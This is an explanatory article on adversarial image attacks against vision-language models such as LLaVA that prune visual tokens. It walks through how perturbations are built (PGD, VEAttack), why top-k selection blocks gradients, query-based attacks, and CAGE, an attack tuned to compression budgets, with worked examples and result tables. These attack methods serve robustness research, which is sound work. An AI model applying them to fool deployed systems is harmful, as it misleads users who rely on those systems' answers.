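# Why adversarial attacks built on full models weaken or miss failures when a model ranks and prunes its tokens

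## How models prune tokens and how attacks on the full model are made

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question, and generates an answer. It represents the image as several hundred vectors, called visual tokens, and much of its computation goes into processing them through its layers. Token pruning reduces this computation by scoring the tokens by importance during inference, keeping the highest-ranked and discarding the rest.

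An adversarial attack is a change to the image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the model answer wrongly. Attackers normally compute it on the full model, which keeps all its tokens, but an operator may run a pruned version of that model for speed. In 2026, researchers began to study whether the attack still works on the pruned version and whether it finds the failures that matter there, and their published answers conflict.

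### From image to answer

Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Recent studies add newer models such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but LLaVA-1.5's three-part design is simple and still common.

The first part is a vision encoder, CLIP, which cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a visual token. Inside the encoder, every token draws information from every other token. The attention weight, which the network computes anew for each image, sets how much it draws. This weight is the softmax of q·k/√d, where q is a vector from the token that is drawing, k is a vector from the token it draws on, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights each token assigns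 sum to one. CLIP also has an extra token, the CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and summarizes the whole image.

A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each visual token to the vector size of the language model, Vicuna. The language model receives the 576 visual tokens together with the text, typically fewer than 100 tokens, and produces its answer one token at a time. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the language model.

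For n tokens of vector size d, one layer of the language model costs roughly

4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

arithmetic operations, where m is the width of the layer's feed-forward part. Papers on pruning usually stress the middle term, which grows with the square of the token count. For a single LLaVA-1.5 image that term is in fact small. Its ratio to the first term is n/2d, or about 0.07 for 676 tokens and the vector size of 5,120 that *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports, so the cost falls roughly in proportion to the number of tokens removed. The square begins to bite with high-resolution images and video. LLaVA-NeXT makes 2,880 tokens from one large image, and Qwen2.5-VL accepts up to 16,000 across several images or a video. At that length, with the same vector size, the middle term would overtake the first.

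### Score, sort, keep k, discard

*VisionZip* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ranks 576 patch tokens by how much attention each receives from the CLS token near the end of the encoder, then keeps the k highest. This is called top-k selection, and k is the token budget. Suppose six tokens score 0.30, 0.22, 0.17, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.05, and the budget is three. The fourth token is dropped just as the sixth is, even though it scored only 0.01 less than the third. VisionZip reduces the loss slightly by averaging the leftover tokens into a few merged ones, so it combines pruning and merging, which are both forms of token compression.

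Pruning lowers accuracy on ordinary images only modestly. Without any retraining, LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip kept 98.5% of its average score over eleven benchmarks at 192 tokens and 94.0% at 64. One reason is that CLS attention is very uneven. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* that the top fifth of the visual tokens receive about 80% of it.

Other compressors differ in where they act, how they score and how many tokens they keep. Eight of them recur in the attack literature.

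| Compressor | Where it acts | What decides which tokens stay |
|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | After the encoder | Attention from the CLS token; merges the rest |
| VisPruner | After the encoder | Attention from the CLS token, then removal of near-duplicates among the others |
| PruMerge | After the encoder | Unusually high attention from the CLS token; merges the rest |
| FlowCut | After the encoder | Flow of information across layers |
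| DivPrune | After the encoder | Diversity of the kept set, not attention |
| FastV | Inside the language model, typically after layer 2 | Attention within the language model |
| PyramidDrop | Inside the language model, in several stages | Attention from the last text token |
| SparseVLM | Inside the language model, at several layers | Attention from the text tokens most relevant to the image; merges low-scoring tokens |

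The original PruMerge does not keep a fixed number k of tokens. *LLaVA-PruMerge* (Shang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) keeps every token whose CLS attention is an outlier, defined as more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. It therefore keeps more tokens for a page of dense text than for a billboard against a blue sky, with an average of about 32. But the attack studies run PruMerge at set budgets such as 64 or 192 tokens, so their results describe an adapted version.

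Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced FastV in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, after noticing that the deeper layers of the language model give image tokens very little attention. FastV ranks tokens by the average attention each receives from all the others, though later papers describe it as using only the attention of the last text token. Dropping half the image tokens after layer 2 cut the computation of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 by 45%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks they tested. Zhang and colleagues, who designed VisPruner, criticise this kind of score because text tokens in the early layers attend more to the visual tokens nearest to them in the sequence. Those tokens come from the bottom of the picture, so the ranking can discard an object in the middle even without an attack.

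Where a model prunes its tokens matters to an attacker. A compressor that runs after the encoder doesn't use the question, so it keeps the same tokens whatever the user asks, and anyone who has the encoder can compute the attention scores. FastV, PyramidDrop and SparseVLM use the text to rank tokens inside the language model, which the attacker may not have. Some systems prune in both places. *DUET-VLM* (2026), for example, runs a variant of VisionZip and then PyramidDrop. Many newer encoders have no CLS token, as *ERASE* (2026) points out, so adapting the attention-based methods to them directly requires the full table of attention between all pairs of patches. *LoopZip* (2026), a compressor from November of that year, still uses the older VisionZip, FastV and SparseVLM as baselines.

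Top-k selection also occurs in text-only models. Mixture-of-experts models score a set of sub-networks for each token and run only the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek's V3.2 models use a form of sparse attention, in which each new token attends only to the top-ranked earlier ones. This is less permanent than pruning, because a skipped token stays in memory and later steps can attend to it, whereas FastV removes a dropped token from all later layers.

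### How an attacker builds a perturbation

A computer stores an image as a grid of colour values from 0 to 255. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, changing each value by no more than a perturbation bound ε. A common choice for ε is 2/255, which allows a change of at most two of the 255 steps. Within this bound, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises a loss L, which measures harm to the model.

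The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which gives for every colour value the direction in which a small change would increase L. A procedure called backpropagation obtains the gradient by working back from the loss to the pixels, one operation at a time, and so depends on each operation having a usable derivative. PGD then runs as follows:

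1. Start from a random δ within the bound.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the gradient of L.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge (the projection).
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ)) ).

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits the change to each colour value to ε = 2/255 and uses 100 steps of size α = 0.5/255. Four steps in the same direction are enough to reach the limit, so most of the 100 steps revise earlier changes.

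The attacker's choice of loss determines how much of the model they need access to. With white-box access, the attacker has all the weights and gradients and, if the model prunes, the pruning rule. The natural loss is then the negative log-probability of the correct answer, whose gradient must be backpropagated through the whole language model. With black-box access, the attacker has none of this and can at most submit inputs. Gray-box access is in between, and in this literature usually means that the attacker has the vision encoder, which is often public, but not the language model or the compressor. An attacker without access to the target can also compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it works on the target too, which is the usual meaning of transfer.

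The gray-box attack that serves as the main baseline in this field is VEAttack. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, ignore the question and the answer altogether and try to make the encoder's output as unlike its clean value as they can:

maximise −cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f(x) stands for the patch tokens that the encoder produces from x, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. One perturbation then serves for every question about the image. Mei and colleagues prove that a change in the tokens cannot vanish on its way to the language model: if the projector is a single matrix W, the change after it is at least σ_min(W) times the change before it, where σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value. The proof assumes a linear projector. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer one, so for that model the evidence is the experiments.

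With a perturbation limit of 2/255, VEAttack cut the image-captioning score of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 115.5 to 10.8. Applying the same loss to the CLS token alone only cut the score to 43.6, which is consistent with the model's design, since LLaVA passes the patch tokens to the language model. At 4/255, VEAttack took 8.5 hours on the captioning set and cut the score to 7.1. A white-box attack cut it to 3.1 but took an estimated 41.9 hours.

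VEAttack's perturbations vary widely in how well they transfer to models with a different encoder. Those that Mei and colleagues computed on standard CLIP, at the much looser bound of 16/255, lowered Qwen-VL's caption score only from 138.5 to 131.2, but MiniGPT-4's from 96.7 to 55.2. Perturbations computed on FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks, lowered the same two scores to 101.4 and 8.9. A full model and its pruned version are much more alike, since they run the same encoder with the same weights and differ only in which tokens go on to the later layers. VEAttack's loss covers all 576 tokens, including any that a compressor would drop.

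### What "fail to transfer" can mean

Nearly every experiment reports clean accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, the share it answers correctly on attacked ones. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack or a weaker model. The floor for robust accuracy is above zero because a model can answer some questions correctly without the image. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA no visual tokens, and it still correctly answered 44.3% of their sample from VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs. On TextVQA, where the answer is usually written somewhere in the picture, it correctly answered 10.3%.

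Neither figure shows whether pruning caused a given error. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running every attacked image twice, once with all tokens and once with the compressor on. It defines a compression-specific failure as an attacked input that the full model still answers correctly and the compressed model gets wrong. It counts only images that both versions answered correctly before the attack, which excludes errors that compression alone had already caused.

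The claim that full-model attacks "fail to transfer" to pruned models can therefore mean three different things. One is that nobody can compute the attack through the pruning step, because backpropagation breaks down there. This makes it harder to create an attack, but anyone can still feed an existing perturbation to any model. VEAttack avoids the difficulty even during creation, because its loss is computed at the encoder's output.

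It can also mean that the attack does less damage once the model prunes, which is measured by comparing accuracies, or that the attack does not reveal the failures that only pruning causes. An attack that greatly lowers the full model's accuracy can still miss these failures, because an image the full model gets wrong cannot count as a compression-specific failure, even if the pruned model gets it wrong too.

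Three papers give different explanations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, argue that the discrete selection step blocks the gradient, which makes ordinary gradient-based attacks ineffective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the attack is partly directed at tokens that the compressor then discards, so it overstates the pruned model's robustness. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, argue that pruning can protect the model. They remove visual tokens that lie far from the language model's feature space, and report fewer hallucinations and more resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

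These explanations can each be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the attack weakens because gradients can't pass through the token selection step, replacing that step with a smooth approximation when computing the attack should restore its strength. If it weakens because it targets tokens that the model then prunes, aiming the same attack at the tokens the model keeps should be enough. If pruning itself makes the model more robust, the attack should stay weak even when the attacker knows exactly how the model chooses its tokens.

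## The view that discrete selection blocks the gradient

In January 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness of gradient attacks on pruned models to discrete top-k selection, which either keeps a token or drops it. Their wording varies in strength. When they argue for a new kind of attack, they write that discrete operations "render gradient-based optimization ineffective". When they describe their experiments, they write that existing attacks "cannot be directly applied" to a pruned model, and in their review of earlier work they call such attacks only difficult to apply. Because of this view, they computed their standard gradient attack on the full model and then fed the resulting images to the pruned one.

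They tested FastV, PyramidDrop and SparseVLM, which they describe as scoring visual tokens by the attention they receive from the text. The computation is smooth up to these scores, so backpropagation can compute how much each pixel affects each score. The problem arises when the compressor uses the scores to decide which tokens to keep.

### Top-k selection as a mask

Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k*, write this decision as a mask, which has one entry per token:

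mᵢ(s) = 1 if sᵢ is among the k highest scores, and 0 otherwise.

If the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 and the token budget is two, the mask is (1, 0, 1). Multiplying each token's vector by its mask entry leaves the kept tokens unchanged and sets the others to zero. A real compressor deletes the others instead, but the argument about derivatives is the same.

Suppose the first score now falls gradually. At 0.6, 0.4 and 0.21 the mask is still (1, 0, 1), so its derivative with respect to that score is zero. Just below 0.2, the mask becomes (0, 1, 1). At 0.2, where the two scores tie, the derivative is undefined because the first two mask entries jump between 0 and 1. *Fast LapSum* (2026) notes that an arbitrarily small change in one score can flip its entry. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, add that the usual algorithms swap positions in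 a list, and a swap has no gradient.

In *Sparsifying Transformer Models with Trainable Representation Pooling*, Pietruszka, Borchmann and Garncarek (2020) explain the same obstacle geometrically. They wanted a text summariser to learn which parts of a long document to keep. A list of n scores is a point in n-dimensional space, and the space divides into n! regions, one for each possible ordering of the tokens. Three tokens, for example, give six regions. Top-k selection passes on the same tokens everywhere inside a region, so its derivative with respect to the scores is zero there. Ties occur only on the borders between regions, which have no volume, so the derivative is zero "almost everywhere" in the mathematical sense.

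A pixel can still affect the pruned model's answer in two ways: by changing the content of the kept tokens, or by changing which tokens the model keeps. Let x be a pixel value, zᵢ the vector of token i, and uᵢ = mᵢzᵢ what the later layers receive. The chain rule then gives the derivative of the loss L as

∂L/∂x = Σᵢ mᵢ (∂L/∂uᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂x) + Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂L/∂mᵢ)(∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂x).

The part before the plus sign describes content and works as it does in any network. The part after it describes selection and contains the factor ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ, which is zero, so the selection part is zero however strongly the pixels affect the scores. Standard software treats the list of kept positions as a constant and returns only the content part, without an error message.

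An attacker with white-box access can therefore run PGD on a pruned model, so "cannot be directly applied" is too strong if taken literally. The resulting perturbation damages the tokens the model currently keeps. Because PGD moves in finite steps, it may accidentally cross a tie between token scores and change which tokens are kept, but the gradient never directs it towards swaps that would help the attack.

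Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who favour a different explanation of why attacks weaken, find the same division. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the token budget, so they give each token a probability πᵢ of surviving, which depends on its rank. They measure its distortion dᵢ as one minus the cosine similarity between its clean and attacked vectors. When an attacker maximises the sum of πᵢdᵢ, the gradient is

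Σᵢ ( πᵢ∇dᵢ + dᵢ∇πᵢ ).

The term πᵢ∇dᵢ increases the distortion of tokens that are likely to survive. The term dᵢ∇πᵢ should push the most distorted tokens up the ranking, but it depends on ranks, which are whole numbers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe its gradients as sparse, unstable and sometimes ill-defined at the points where tokens swap ranks. They conclude that in practice the attack mostly damages tokens that the model was already likely to keep.

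### A jump rather than a kink

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues correctly call the discrete operations non-differentiable, but most neural networks contain non-differentiable parts that attackers can ignore. One is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Another is max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

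*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper usually cited for PGD, argues that these kinks shouldn't matter in practice because an input will almost never land exactly on one. But *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) points out that a perturbation can move a unit across its kink, which subtly affects attacks, and that substituting smooth functions when computing the gradient compensates for this.

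Inputs almost never land exactly on a ReLU's kink, but exact ties between scores in top-k selection are just as rare. The two differ when an input crosses such a point, because the output of top-k selection can jump while a ReLU is continuous. If a ReLU's input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, its output rises only from 0 to 0.01, so using the gradient from either side for a short step across the kink causes only a small error.

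Max-pooling is continuous too, even though it selects. It ranks values by their own size, so two values are equal at the moment they change places, and it doesn't matter which one is passed on. Token pruning ranks tokens by their scores but passes on their content. Two tokens with equal scores can contain opposite evidence about the answer, in which case the output jumps when they change places. The gradient just before the jump does not indicate its size or direction.

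Pietruszka and colleagues call it a misconception that top-k selection is hard to train because it is non-differentiable. In their view, it is non-differentiable only at ties, much as ReLU is only at zero, and the real problem is the zero gradient everywhere else, which they call an extreme case of the vanishing gradient problem. An attacker also has to deal with the jump when the selected set changes. Even a nonzero gradient would apply only to the current set of tokens, and the damage may come from the set selected after the jump.

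### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose a model has four tokens, and each token's value is a single number instead of a vector. Their scores are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, and their values are 2, 2, −3 and 0.5. The model outputs the mean of the values it receives, and its answer is correct if the output is positive. The pruned version keeps the two tokens with the highest scores.

| Change to the input | Full model | Pruned model |
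|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375, correct | 2, correct |
| Every value lowered by 0.4 | −0.025, wrong | 1.6, correct |
| Score of token 2 lowered by 0.06, score of token 3 raised by 0.06 | 0.375, correct | −0.5, wrong |

On the clean input, the full model computes (2 + 2 − 3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375. The pruned model keeps tokens 1 and 2 and computes (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

A full-model attack starts from the gradient of the full model's output, which is 1/4 for each of the four values. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it lowers all four values by the same amount. With a limit of 0.4 per value, the values become 1.6, 1.6, −3.4 and 0.1, and their mean is −0.025. The full model's answer is now wrong, but the pruned model's output is (1.6 + 1.6)/2 = 1.6, so its answer is still correct. Both outputs fell by 0.4, but the pruned model's output started much further from zero because pruning had removed the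 token with value −3.

Moving the two scores puts token 2 at 0.54 and token 3 at 0.56. The pruned model now keeps tokens 1 and 3, and its output is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5. The full model still averages all four values and gets 0.375, so this is a compression-specific failure.

The gradient of the pruned model would not lead PGD to this failure. The derivative of the pruned output is 1/2 with respect to the values of tokens 1 and 2, and zero with respect to the other two values and all four scores. An attacker following that gradient would have to lower the values of tokens 1 and 2 by more than 2 each to make the answer wrong, whereas a change of just over 0.05 in two scores is enough. Even when those scores are as close as 0.551 and 0.549, the output is still 2 and its derivative with respect to the scores is still zero, so neither indicates that the failure is near.

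The full model's derivative with respect to the scores is also zero, because in this example the full model doesn't use them. Replacing top-k selection with a smooth rule would therefore not help an attacker who computes the perturbation on the full model. The discreteness of pruning can explain why it is hard to optimise an attack against the pruned model, but not why an attack computed on the full model misses the swap, since that computation never includes the selection step.

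### When scores also weight the tokens

Some models use a score twice, to choose an item and then to weight it. Mixture-of-experts models usually multiply the output of each chosen sub-network by its score, which acts as a gate. Sander and colleagues show that the mask alone has derivative zero, but the score times the mask has derivative one for every kept item.

If the four-token model weights its tokens this way, its pruned output is (0.90·2 + 0.60·2)/2 = 1.5. The derivative is now 1 for the scores of tokens 1 and 2 and still 0 for those of tokens 3 and 4, so an attacker who wants a lower output lowers the scores of tokens 1 and 2. Lowering each by 0.11 brings them to 0.79 and 0.49, and the gradient predicts an output of 1.28. But token 2 now ranks below token 3, so the actual output is (0.79·2 − 0.50·3)/2 = 0.04. Because the model now uses token 3, the attacker can also follow the gradient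 by raising that token's score, and two more steps of 0.01 bring the output to −0.01.

The attack succeeds partly by luck. Until the swap, the gradient contained no information about the value of token 3. If that value had been 3 instead of −3, the same change of 0.11 would have produced an output of 1.54, higher than at the start. The gate gives the attacker a reason to push a helpful token down the ranking, but no information about the value of the token that will replace it.

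Pietruszka and colleagues went further in their summariser by blending tokens in pairs, with weights that depend on both scores, so that some gradient also reaches tokens outside the top k. Their operator is still not differentiable where scores tie, as they point out, but it has the advantage of a useful gradient away from those ties.

In a vision-language model, attention weights can act as gates. The attention weights FastV uses to score visual tokens also determine how much each token contributes to the text tokens in that layer. The loss therefore generally has a non-zero derivative with respect to these weights, even for tokens that FastV is about to drop. That derivative measures how the loss would change if the text tokens drew slightly more on a visual token in this one layer, not the effect of removing the token from all later layers. VisionZip provides less of this signal because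 the CLS attention weights it uses feed only the CLS token in that layer, and the language model never receives that token.

Attackers can also get around the missing gradient in other ways. They can replace the mask with a smooth approximation during backpropagation, as *Fast LapSum* does for training, or use only the encoder's gradients, as Yan and colleagues do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues themselves apply PGD to the scores just before the selection step.

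### Attacks that only query the model

If the missing gradient were the only obstacle, an attack that needs no gradient should succeed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested two such attacks, which submit images to the model and observe only its answers.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and moves it towards the original. In each round, a binary search finds the boundary between right and wrong answers. The attack then submits many randomly shifted copies of the boundary image and uses the model's right and wrong answers to estimate the gradient's direction. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate the gradient. It considers only directions in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction of one block of values at a time and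 keeps the change if it leads to a wrong answer closer to the original image.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave each attack 600 queries and a perturbation bound of 32/255. The target models pruned at layer 2 and kept 20% of their visual tokens. The questions came from TextVQA and from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. They used only questions that the model answered differently when they withheld the image. They compared these attacks with T-CAA, their own attack, which they compute on a surrogate model and aim at the token ranking. The table gives the loss of accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy, first for the pruned model and then for the full model on the same attacked images.

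| Target and questions | HopSkipJump: pruned / full | RayS: pruned / full | T-CAA: pruned / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 12 / 2 | 11 / 1 | 58 / 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 6 / 1 | 16 / 7 | 53 / 14 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 27 / 29 | 33 / 33 | 50 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 30 / 42 | 2 / 2 | 43 / 12 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of HopSkipJump and RayS to changes in which tokens the model keeps. Each query alters the image slightly, which can change the ranking, so the attacker is in effect probing a different compressed model each time and can't find a consistent boundary. They add that when these attacks do succeed, they harm both the full and the pruned model. The TextVQA results support this, since HopSkipJump damaged the full Qwen2.5-VL more than the pruned version.

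The limit of 600 queries makes the explanation hard to assess. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright begin with 100 shifted copies per round and increase the number in proportion to the square root of the round number. The first three rounds use about 414 queries and the fourth needs another 200, so 600 queries cover only three rounds, even before counting the binary searches. RayS starts with large blocks and halves them in stages. On an image of 336 by 336 pixels, 600 queries can't reduce the blocks below about 660 colour values, which is more than the 588 in a single patch. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues themselves write that attacks of this kind often need tens of thousands of queries.

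However, a small query budget may still be enough at such a loose bound. Against a standard ImageNet classifier, HopSkipJump needed only 1,000 queries to bring the median change down to about 15/255. The evaluation lacks a control in which both attacks run against the full model with the same 600 queries. If they did equally badly there, the changing set of tokens would not be the reason. The comparison with T-CAA can't show whether it is the reason either, because that attack is allowed to change the pixels of an added border by up to 255/255, and the border accounts for about 30% of the visual patches.

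With a fixed pruning rule and budget, the same image always leads to the same kept tokens, so the attacker faces one fixed function rather than a different model each time. Its boundary is fixed too, though probably jagged. Jumps in a model's output fall outside the theory behind HopSkipJump, which assumes a twice-differentiable function. But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested the attack on a classifier that takes a vote over random variations of the image, so its answers near the boundary can change from one query to the next. The attack converged slightly more slowly and needed a coarser binary search, but it still succeeded on 82% of images after 2,000 queries, with changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range. Those images were small handwritten digits, which are far easier to search than photographs.

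## The view that the attack is aimed at the wrong tokens

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the attack targets the wrong tokens. An attacker who works on the full model optimises the perturbation over every visual token, but a pruned model's answer depends on the few tokens it keeps. They call this an optimisation-inference mismatch, and it can weaken even VEAttack, whose gradient is usable. If LLaVA keeps 64 of its 576 tokens, the compressor drops eight-ninths of the tokens that VEAttack targets.

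### Two reasons an attack might miss

The first proposed cause is budget dilution, meaning that part of the optimisation goes into tokens that never influence the answer. In the four-token example, lowering every value by 0.4 was a total change of 1.6, and it moved the pruned output from 2 to 1.6. If the attacker instead lowers only the two surviving tokens, by 0.8 each, the total change is the same but the pruned output falls to 1.2, twice as large a drop. The full model's output is −0.025 in both cases because a mean depends only on the total, so in this example targeting the surviving tokens does not weaken the attack on the full model.

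An image attack has no such total to divide, because the perturbation bound limits each colour value separately. Changing one patch by the full 2/255 leaves just as much room in every other patch. Dilution can therefore happen only through pixels that several tokens share. Attention inside the encoder spreads the effect of a single pixel to all 576 tokens, and PGD moves the pixel according to the sign of their combined gradient. If raising a pixel would add 1 unit of distortion to the kept tokens and remove 3 units from the discarded ones, a full-token attack lowers the pixel, which reduces distortion in the tokens that the pruned model uses.

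Dilution is also only partial with VisionZip and PruMerge, because some of the distortion in the leftover tokens reaches the language model through merged tokens. Merged tokens made up a tenth of VisionZip's token budget in these experiments.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the second cause dependency disruption. The language model combines information from all the tokens it receives, so an attack on the full model may succeed through many small errors spread over both the object in question and the background. When a compressor removes the background tokens, the attention weights must sum to one over the remaining tokens, and an effect that relied on the missing ones may disappear.

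They present this explanation only as a possibility, and none of their experiments distinguishes it from dilution. It also fits VEAttack less well than it fits an attack on the whole model. The compressors in their study run after the encoder and leave its internal interactions intact. VEAttack's loss doesn't include the language model, so its perturbations could depend on interactions there only by chance.

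### Matching the attack to the token budget

To test for a mismatch, Zhang, Liu and colleagues changed VEAttack's loss to cover only the tokens with the highest attention scores, which they reselected at every step. They then ran the attacked images through LLaVA with VisionZip at three token budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so the strongest attack has the lowest figure in each column. The full-token attack's figures equal their VisionZip results on VQA-v2, which suggests the researchers used the same thousand questions.

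| Tokens the attack targets | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 55.7 | 53.5 | 49.7 |
| Top 192 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 45.3 |
| Top 64 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| Top 16 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 44.4 |

The matched attack is the strongest in every column. It lowers the robust accuracy of the model that keeps 16 tokens to 44.4%, compared with 49.7% for the full-token attack. But an attack aimed at too few tokens can be weaker than the full-token attack. The 16-token attack leaves the 192-token model at 60.4%, 4.7 points higher than the full-token attack does, presumably because many of the other 176 kept tokens still contain usable evidence.

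Matching the attack's token count exactly to the model's makes little difference. The attack on 192 tokens comes within 0.1 points of the matched attack when the model keeps 64 tokens, and within 0.9 points when it keeps 16. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error of each accuracy, which is about 1.6 points with a thousand questions. The advantage of matching also does not grow as the share of discarded tokens rises from 67% to 97%. It is 5.0 points at 192 tokens, 4.8 at 64 and 5.3 at 16. The advantage at 16 tokens could hardly have been larger, because the model answers 44.3% of these questions correctly with no image.

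The table has no column for the full model, so it doesn't show whether attacking the 192 highest-ranked tokens is more effective because the model prunes or would be more effective on any version of LLaVA. The results for CAGE, the attack that Zhang, Liu and colleagues developed from this experiment, help decide between these explanations.

### How CAGE works

An attacker usually doesn't know the token budget, and guessing too low weakens the attack. CAGE (Compression-AliGnEd attack) therefore averages over a range of budgets. Like VEAttack, it needs access only to the vision encoder.

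At each PGD step, CAGE ranks the tokens by their current attention scores, counting from zero, and computes a survival probability for each:

πᵢ = P(K > rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the token's rank and K is the unknown budget. Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat every budget from 16 to 192 as equally likely. The 16 highest-ranked tokens survive under all of these budgets, so their probability is 1. It then falls steadily, to 0.73 for the 64th token and 0.37 for the 128th, and is zero for the 384 lowest-ranked tokens. They decided against using the attention scores themselves as weights. A few tokens receive most of the attention, which would leave almost no weight for the middle ranks, and a compressor may well keep those.

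The first of CAGE's two losses, expected feature disruption, is the weighted mean distortion

L_EFD = Σᵢ πᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ πᵢ,

where dᵢ is again the distortion of token i. With these weights, the 64 highest-ranked tokens count for 55% of the loss. They would count for 11% if all 576 tokens had equal weight.

Because the gradient of πᵢ is unreliable, this loss can't dependably change the ranking. The second loss, rank distortion alignment, supplies a smooth substitute. A softmax over the distortions gives each token a share pᵢ, and a softmax over the attention scores gives it a share qᵢ. The loss, which CAGE also maximises, is

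L_RDA = Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ.

For fixed pᵢ, L_RDA is highest when each token's share of the scores, qᵢ, equals its share of the distortion, pᵢ, so that the most distorted tokens also have the highest scores. Its derivative with respect to the score of token i is pᵢ − qᵢ. Maximising L_RDA therefore pushes up the score of any token whose share of the distortion is larger than its share of the scores, even if the token ranks far below the cutoff. CAGE maximises L_EFD + λL_RDA, with λ set to 0.005.

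In the January preprint, Zhang, Liu and colleagues write that for this second loss they treat the distortion shares pᵢ as a fixed target and also stop gradients through the score shares qᵢ, which means backpropagation treats both as constants. The derivative of the loss would then be zero, so the attack could not optimise it. The algorithm in their appendix has no such stop and differentiates the whole sum. The instruction to stop gradients through qᵢ is probably a slip, since fixing the distortions and letting the gradient pass through the scores would have exactly the effect they describe.

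Their ablation suggests that the second loss has some effect, though less clearly than they conclude. On VQA-v2 with VisionZip, adding it to the first loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points on the full model and by 1.9 to 3.0 points on the compressed ones. These differences are all in the same direction, but they come from the same images, and the smaller ones could be due to chance.

The L_RDA term may also be too small to explain all of the measured improvement. If the scores are plain attention weights from the CLS token, they sum to at most one over the 576 patches, and a softmax over such small numbers is almost flat. Under that assumption, L_RDA can vary by less than 0.02, or less than 0.0001 after multiplying by λ, while the distortion loss is of the order of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a term this small should matter mainly for pixels where the distortion gradient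 is close to zero. Either the code rescales the scores, or part of the measured improvement is noise. The sweep over λ doesn't show which explanation is right. At 32 tokens, robust accuracy was 46.0% without the term, 43.0% with λ at 0.001, and 43.1% with λ at 0.005.

### Results on five compressors

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested CAGE on LLaVA with VisionZip, VisPruner, DivPrune, FlowCut and PruMerge, at a perturbation bound of 2/255. They took 1,000 questions each from VQA-v2, TextVQA and GQA, whose questions often require several steps of reasoning about objects and their relations. They counted an answer as correct if it contained any of the reference answers as whole words.

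Robust accuracy was lower under CAGE than under VEAttack in all 75 combinations of compressor, budget and question set. The table gives robust accuracy under CAGE, averaged over the five compressors. The figures in brackets are how many points lower it is than under VEAttack.

| Tokens kept | GQA | TextVQA | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (full model) | 39.4 (2.9) | 26.5 (8.2) | 49.4 (6.4) |
| 192 | 36.2 (4.6) | 23.4 (10.1) | 47.2 (8.2) |
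| 128 | 35.7 (5.2) | 21.9 (11.3) | 46.8 (8.1) |
| 64 | 34.9 (5.3) | 18.9 (12.2) | 45.0 (9.0) |
| 32 | 33.8 (5.2) | 18.2 (10.9) | 44.0 (8.1) |
| 16 | 33.1 (5.6) | 15.7 (9.8) | 42.9 (7.4) |

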